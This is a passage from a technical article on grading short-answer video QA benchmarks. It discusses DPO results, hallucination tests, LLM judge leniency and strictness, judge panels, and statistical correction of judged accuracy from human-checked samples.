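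In a multiple-choice test, a model can't gain points by writing more or sounding confident. In *VideoPASTA*, Kulkarni and Fazli (2025) trained four newer video models on LLaVA-Hound's preference pairs and tested them on seven benchmarks, most of them multiple-choice. Scores fell in 23 of the 28 comparisons, usually by one to three points. Kulkarni and Fazli were promoting a rival method, so they had little incentive to get the best out of these pairs. The newer models were also already stronger, and they may have learned little from answers written by an older model.

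*LeanPO* (2025) reports milder results from comparing DPO on the same source of data with supervised training for two Qwen models. On Video-MME, a multiple-choice benchmark, DPO was better by 0.8 points for one model and 0.1 for the other. On two further tests the difference ranged from −0.5 to +2.1 points. On MVBench, also multiple-choice, Huang and colleagues found that Hound-DPO lowered PLLaVA's score by 1.3 points and raised Video-LLaVA's by 0.3. All of these gains are much smaller than those on MSVD-QA and MSRVTT-QA. The multiple-choice tests have harder questions about order and movement, so they could miss a model's better recognition of objects, but their results make it less likely that the pairs improved video understanding in general.

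Results on ActivityNet-QA, a judged dataset with many yes-or-no answers, suggest the same conclusion. Hound-DPO lowered the reported scores of both PLLaVA and Video-LLaVA on this dataset.

Tests designed to measure hallucination give clearer evidence that preference training can reduce it. When Huang and colleagues trained Video-LLaVA with ordinary DPO on their own data, its overall VideoHallucer score rose from 17.8 to 38.1 percent, and it kept its accuracy on the basic questions. The full VistaDPO method raised the score to 54.3 percent. *Self-alignment of Large Video Language Models with Refined Regularized Preference Optimization* (2025) reports VideoHallucer gains of 9.8, 5.7 and 4.8 points for three models trained with a variant of preference optimization. The same models improved by less than one point on TempCompass, a general test of how well a model follows events over time.

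Hallucination can decrease while general ability gets worse. In *PaMi-VDPO* (2025), preference training did better than supervised training on two hallucination tests. Supervised training improved general-task results, whereas ordinary DPO lowered them, and a version of DPO that contrasted videos lost 2 percent on Video-MME. A researcher who relied on general scores would have picked supervised training, which did worse on the hallucination tests.

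Among models compared without regard to preference training, a more accurate model can also hallucinate more. Gong and colleagues found that the video agent with the best accuracy on two general benchmarks had the lowest overall VideoHallucer score of the five systems. They also checked the evidence behind correct answers and found that between 42 and 65 percent of those answers could lack support in the video.

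LLaVA-NeXT-Video's score on ActivityNet-QA rose from 53.5 to 60.2 percent after DPO. This is somewhat better evidence than an equal gain on MSVD-QA would be, because wording can raise the score less on ActivityNet-QA, and its balance of "yes" and "no" answers keeps a model from gaining much by always giving the same one. The model probably answers more of these questions correctly, provided that the same judge graded both versions. Only a check of its full answers against the videos could show whether it also stopped adding things that the videos don't show.

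## How can short video answers be graded better?

OpenAI has retired GPT-3.5, so researchers who want to keep using MSVD-QA need a new judge anyway. Newer models make fewer mistakes, but the kinds of mistakes vary a lot between models. Prompts, panels of judges and better reference material each solve part of the problem. Researchers can also check a sample of answers by hand and use the results to correct the score.

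### Newer judges and stricter prompts

*How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (Vaugrante and Hagendorff, 2026) compared 60 ways of setting up a judge, combining ten recent models with three prompts and two levels of reasoning effort. Each combination graded the same 600 answers to questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a dataset of very hard questions. As in the Video-ChatGPT protocol, the judge received the question, the reference answer and the answer to be graded. The average accuracy was 96.5 percent, even the worst combination reached 92.7 percent, and less reasoning effort made no difference.

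These figures may be somewhat too high, because Vaugrante and Hagendorff took a verdict as correct whenever at least 90 percent of the combinations gave it. A mistake that nearly all judges share therefore counts as a correct verdict. The researchers settled the other 47 answers by hand, and average accuracy on those was only 64.4 percent.

Leniency here means the share of a judge's errors that are false acceptances. On 124 answers where a few combinations disagreed with the rest, it ranged from 0 percent for GPT-5.5 and two other models to 100 percent for Gemini 3.7 Flash. Some of these percentages are based on very few errors (GPT-5.5 made only five), but the models also differed clearly on the full set, where leniency was 41 percent for GPT-5.6 Terra and 97 percent for Gemini 3.7 Flash. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote all the answers, so Gemini 3.7 Flash may have favored a related model.

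Detailed prompts made judges stricter. The most detailed one added explicit rules, a step-by-step procedure and more examples, and average leniency fell from 81.3 to 52.4 percent. That sounds like an improvement, but the number of errors rose. The published error totals and leniency figures give these counts:

| Judge | Prompt | Accuracy | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
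| All ten models | minimal | 96.6% | 330 | 76 |
| All ten models | detailed | 96.0% | 249 | 226 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | minimal | 97.4% | 22 | 9 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | detailed | 93.5% | 22 | 56 |
| gpt-oss 120b | minimal | 97.9% | 16 | 9 |
| gpt-oss 120b | detailed | 97.6% | 4 | 25 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | minimal | 93.7% | 74 | 2 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | detailed | 94.7% | 61 | 2 |

Across all ten models, the detailed prompt removed a quarter of the false acceptances but tripled the false rejections. With GPT-5.6 Terra, OpenAI's recommended replacement for the last GPT-3.5 release, it did not reduce the total number of false acceptances and added 47 false rejections. A stricter prompt can thus lower a model's score without making the grading more accurate. Worked examples improved a judge in the image study by Mañas and colleagues, so the effect of a longer prompt evidently depends on the model and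 the task.

A judge can also be too strict from the start. Chae, Yeom and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Case Law*, used GPT-4o to grade answers about Korean fire-safety law against the fire agency's official replies. Two of them also rated GPT-4o's own answers by hand. The judge rejected a right answer in 10.8 percent of all cases and accepted a wrong one in 0.9 percent, which means it accepted about 85 percent of the right answers and 3 percent of the wrong ones. GPT-4o's accuracy was 62.1 percent by the judge's grades and 72.0 percent by the human ratings.

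The false rejections occurred mostly when the reference answer was short and GPT-4o's answer was more specific. This problem is extreme in MSVD-QA, where the reference answers are single words. The judge's instructions also required an answer to be "sufficiently comprehensive", which may have made the grading stricter. A new judge may therefore not err towards acceptance as GPT-3.5 often did, so the direction of error has to be measured for each judge, prompt and dataset.

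### Panels of judges

Another option is to ask several judges and take the majority verdict. If each of three judges errs with probability $e$, and their errors are independent, the majority errs with probability

$$3e^2 - 2e^3$$

If three judges each make errors 10 percent of the time, independently of one another, their majority vote is wrong 2.8 percent of the time, so the panel removes nearly three quarters of the errors. But the panel does worse than a single judge on cases that each judge is more likely than not to get wrong. If each judge has a 60 percent chance of wrongly accepting a certain kind of vague answer, the majority accepts it 64.8 percent of the time. If all three judges make the same mistakes, the panel removes none of them.

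*The Linguistic Knowledge Benchmark* (Lelièvre, Mackintosh and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models have the linguistic knowledge that early literacy teaching relies on, using short answers about English and Kiswahili. Three models from different companies graded the answers: Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.6 Terra and Gemini 3.6 Flash. All three agreed on 92.1 percent of the English answers and 97.0 percent of the Kiswahili ones. Lelièvre and colleagues found no meaningful tendency for judges to be more lenient towards models from their own company.

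Their prompt tells the judges to ignore differences in capitals, hyphens and spacing but never to accept a synonym. This is close to exact match, and on MSVD-QA the judges would again reject "soccer ball" for "ball". The rule makes more sense for questions about terminology, if the list of accepted answers is complete. During development, Lelièvre and colleagues noticed that many models kept giving the same valid synonym, which was missing from the list. Three judges following the prompt would all have rejected it, so the majority vote would not have revealed the error.

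They could find such gaps because each judge had to give a written reason for its verdict. The Video-ChatGPT prompt bans explanations, so removing that ban would be an easy improvement. The reason may not reflect how the judge reached its verdict, but it can help a person find a bad reference answer.

Vaugrante and Hagendorff tested panels of language models only on rating the sentiment or toxicity of sentences. Averaging the ratings of three different models reduced the deviation from human ratings by 35 to 37 percent, and adding more models helped little. These results don't show how much a panel would improve yes-or-no grading of short video answers.

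### Judges that can't be retired

An open-weight judge is a model that anyone can download and keep, so a researcher can run the same model years later on new answers. This solves the problem that made the old GPT-3.5 scores impossible to repeat. The prompt, software and text-generation settings also have to stay the same, since changing any of them can change a verdict.

Researchers can now keep the judge fixed by using an open-weight model without accepting clearly worse grading. In Vaugrante and Hagendorff's comparison of ten models, OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss 120b was the most accurate, at 97.9 percent. But a fixed judge also keeps its biases. If it accepts "an instrument" for "guitar" today, it will do so in every later paper. A constant bias is less harmful than an unannounced change of judge, because researchers can measure the bias once and publish the result, though they would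 still have to check whether it affects each new model equally.

### Better material for the judge

A judge's accuracy is limited by the reference it compares answers with. Several references per question, as in iVQA, give the judge more acceptable wordings to match, but the literacy benchmark shows that even a list checked by experts can lack valid answers. In *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (Feng, Zhang and Chen, 2026), a study of text questions, exact match rejected 42 percent of the correct answers in one sample. The causes included paraphrases, partly wrong references and incomplete lists.

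Benchmark designers can write rules for what makes an answer correct instead of listing correct answers. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2023) did this in *AutoEval-Video* for 327 questions about YouTube videos. Each question has its own rules, averaging about 300 words, which describe the video, state the key points of a correct answer and explain how to treat doubtful cases. A second team tried to write answers that GPT-4 would grade wrongly under these rules. Each time the second team succeeded, the first team revised the rules, usually about three times in all, until the second team found no more such answers.

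Chen and colleagues compared GPT-4's verdicts on 200 answers with the joint decisions of three people. They repeated the comparison on 50 answers from GPT-4V, the strongest video model they tested.

| Grader | Accuracy on 200 mixed answers | Accuracy on 50 answers from GPT-4V |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 with one prompt for all questions | 87.0% | 69.5% |
| GPT-4 with the first draft of the rules | 91.5% | 88.1% |
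| GPT-4 with the revised rules | 97.0% | 96.6% |
| One person | 97.5% | 94.9% |

With a single prompt for all questions, the judge did far worse on GPT-4V's answers. Chen and colleagues think a stronger model makes fewer obvious mistakes and gives longer explanations, so its wrong answers are harder to recognize. The rules removed nearly all of that difference. The rules would probably help a 2026 judge less than they helped GPT-4, but no prompt can supply facts about the video that the judge doesn't have.

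The rules are expensive. Each item cost $28 on average, including finding a video and writing the question. At that price, a set as large as the MSVD-QA test set, which has 13,157 items, would cost about $370,000. Rules for "what is a man slicing?" could be much shorter, and covering only a few hundred questions would be affordable.

Language models can now write such criteria for much less money. In *LF-VideoQA*, Shaar, Thymes and colleagues (2026) generated and checked more than 6,300 questions about films for about $1,200, or roughly 19 cents each. Each question comes with a short list of claims that a good answer should make, and the judge marks every claim as asserted, contradicted or omitted. This suits long answers better than a single verdict, because mentioning the right word isn't enough. But two people who checked 494 of the claims both considered only 80.4 percent of them factually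 supported. The method also depends on screenplays, which ten-second clips don't have.

These lists don't solve the problem of invented details either. The judge in LF-VideoQA ignores anything an answer adds beyond the listed claims. If a model describes a crowd that isn't in the video and no claim mentions the crowd, the answer's score doesn't drop.

Feng and colleagues tried giving the judge independent evidence. Their grader, FactForm, accepts an answer that matches a reference. Otherwise it consults a note that a language model has written from Wikipedia without seeing the answer being graded. On new answers, the extra evidence made grading more accurate for right answers but more lenient toward wrong ones. On a scale from 0 to 1, FactForm's average error on right answers was 0.082, compared with 0.198 for an ordinary yes-or-no judge. On wrong answers it was 0.073, compared with 0.027.

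For MSVD-QA, a judge could check answers against the other human captions of the same clip, of which there are dozens. These are a natural substitute for Wikipedia, which doesn't describe what happens in the clips. If the reference answer is "vegetable" and several captions mention an onion, the judge would have good reason to accept "onion". The captions contain errors and leave out much of the background, so they would help more with synonyms and levels of detail than with hallucination.

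### How new video benchmarks check their judges

Few researchers check their language-model judge against human judgments. Vaugrante and Hagendorff cite an analysis of text-generation papers in which fewer than 8 percent of the studies that used such a judge did so.

*OVIBench* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark in which a user interrupts a model while it is answering a question about a video. To choose a judge, Liu and colleagues collected human ratings for 415 examples and compared six candidate judges with them on six measures. An open-weight model, Qwen3-VL-235B-A22B, came closest to the human ratings on five of the measures. On one of these, a yes-or-no decision about whether the response did what the user wanted, its mean error was 0.06, while the other five judges had errors between 0.13 and 0.16. A smaller model from the same family did best on the sixth measure, whether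 the response agreed with the video, so Liu and colleagues used it for that measure alone.

This is a sensible way to choose a judge, and it shows that the best choice can depend on what is being graded. The winning judge's reported error is probably a little too low, because Liu and colleagues used the same examples to select the judge and to measure its error. The mean absolute error also doesn't show whether a judge is lenient or strict. To show that, they would have to publish how often it graded too high and how often too low.

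Shaar and colleagues instead tested their judge by having GPT-5.6 Luna, GPT-5.6 Terra and Gemini 3.8 Flash label the same 27,875 claims. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was between 0.71 and 0.78 for the three pairs of models. This is good agreement, so the results don't depend heavily on which of the three is used as the judge. The study's human checks covered the questions, reference answers and claims, but not the judge's verdicts on model answers.

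Agreement between judges doesn't prove that they are correct. The highest kappa in LF-VideoQA was between the two OpenAI models, which may agree partly because they share training methods or data. Judges from different companies can also share mistakes, especially if they all receive the same flawed reference. Feng and colleagues looked at 26 answers that were wrong according to the references but that people found factually correct. Several judges that received only the references agreed well with one another but were mostly wrong, giving these answers average scores between 0.29 and 0.34 out of 1. Judges that also received retrieved facts gave average scores between 0.65 and 0.78. On MSVD-QA, only someone who watches the clip, or a judge with reliable evidence about it, can find this kind of error.

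### Correcting a score from a hand-checked sample

No judge has to be perfect if its error rates are known. Suppose that people watch the clips for a sample of a model's answers and decide which are right. They can then measure $t$ and $f$, the shares of right and wrong answers that the judge accepts. If $p$ is the judged accuracy on the whole test set, solving the earlier formula $p = ta + f(1-a)$ for the true accuracy $a$ gives

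$$a = \frac{p - f}{t - f}$$

Epidemiologists use the same calculation, called the Rogan–Gladen estimator, to work out how common a disease is from an imperfect test. With $p = 0.80$, $t = 0.98$ and $f = 0.30$, the result is

$$a = \frac{0.80 - 0.30}{0.98 - 0.30} \approx 0.735$$

so a judged accuracy of 80 percent corresponds to a true accuracy of 73.5 percent. With a strict judge the correction goes the other way, as in the legal study, where it turns 62.1 percent back into 72.0.

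The people who check the sample have to watch the video. If they only compare each answer with the reference, the correction removes the judge's mistakes but not the dataset's. If they judge by the video, a right answer that the judge rejected because of a bad reference lowers $t$, and the formula accounts for it.

Because $t$ and $f$ come from a sample, they are uncertain, and this widens the interval around the corrected score. Its standard error is approximately

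$$\text{SE}(a) \approx \frac{\sqrt{\text{SE}(p)^2 + a^2\,\text{SE}(t)^2 + (1-a)^2\,\text{SE}(f)^2}}{t - f}$$

If the sample has 400 answers, of which 294 are right and 106 wrong, the standard error of $t$ is 0.8 percentage points, but that of $f$ is 4.5 points because there are so few wrong answers. With a standard error of 0.5 points for $p$, the 95 percent interval for the true accuracy runs from about 69.5 to 77.6 percent. The uncorrected score has a much narrower interval, 79 to 81 percent, but that interval doesn't contain the true accuracy. When $t$ and $f$ are close together, the small denominator makes the corrected score too uncertain to be useful.

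The human labels alone would give an interval of 4.3 points on either side, hardly wider than the 4.1 points from the formula. A different calculation makes better use of the judge. It takes the judge's score on the full test set and adds the average difference between the human and the judge's verdicts on the sample:

$$a \approx p + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(h_i - j_i)$$

Here $n$ is the sample size, $h_i$ is 1 if the person marked answer $i$ correct and 0 otherwise, and $j_i$ is the same for the judge. In the example, the judge wrongly accepted about 32 of the 400 answers and wrongly rejected about 6. The score falls by 26/400, or 6.5 points, to the same 73.5 percent, but the margin shrinks to about 3.1 points. This is the simplest case of a recent statistical method called prediction-powered inference. It requires a random sample of the same model's answers to the same test.

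Researchers can also use labels more efficiently by checking doubtful cases more often. Feng and colleagues labeled all 167 answers on which their grader disagreed with at least one of three ordinary judges, plus 233 drawn at random from the remaining 831. They weighted each label to correct for its chance of being selected. Without such weights, a sample full of disputed answers would make the judge look much worse than it is.

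A paper that compares two models needs a separate sample of answers from each, because error rates measured on one set of answers can be badly wrong for another. In tests by Chen and colleagues, the judge with one shared prompt correctly graded 87.0 percent of mixed answers but only 69.5 percent of GPT-4V's.

For example, suppose two models both have a true accuracy of 73.5 percent, but the judge accepts 40 percent of the second model's wrong answers because of their style, compared with 30 percent of the first's. The second model's judged accuracy is 82.6 percent, against 80.0 for the first. Correcting both scores with the first model's rates gives 77.4 percent for the second and 73.5 for the first. The false lead grows from 2.6 to 3.9 points because dividing by $t - f$ enlarges every difference, including those caused by the judge. The same error can occur when comparing a model before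 and after preference training.

When a separate sample of answers is checked for each model, the uncertainties in their scores also combine. If each corrected score has a margin of error of 3.1 points and the errors are unrelated, the gap between the models has a margin of 4.4 points. Checking both models' answers to the same questions would usually reduce this. Human checkers can also make mistakes. In AutoEval-Video, a single person agreed with the joint decision of three on 94.9 to 97.5 percent of answers, so two people should label each answer and a third should settle disagreements.

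### What to report with a score

A paper that reports judged accuracy on a short-answer video dataset should include:

- **The judge's exact release.** "GPT-3.5" or "gpt-3.5-turbo" is not enough. Researchers should grade all the models they compare with the same release and publish the answers and verdicts, so that others can grade them again later.
- **The full prompt.** This includes any worked examples, the settings for generating text, and the rule for turning a reply into a verdict.
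- **Repeated runs.** Three gradings of the same answers show how much the score varies by chance. They can't reveal a bias that is the same in every run.
- **Exact match beside judged accuracy.** It is harsh on free-form answers, but it never changes and costs nothing. If only the judged score rises, a change in wording or leniency may be the reason.
- **Answer length.** The average number of words for each model, before and after any training, warns readers when two models write in different styles.
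- **A human-checked sample for each model.** The paper should state how many answers people checked against the video, how many right answers the judge rejected and how many wrong ones it accepted, and give the corrected score with its interval.
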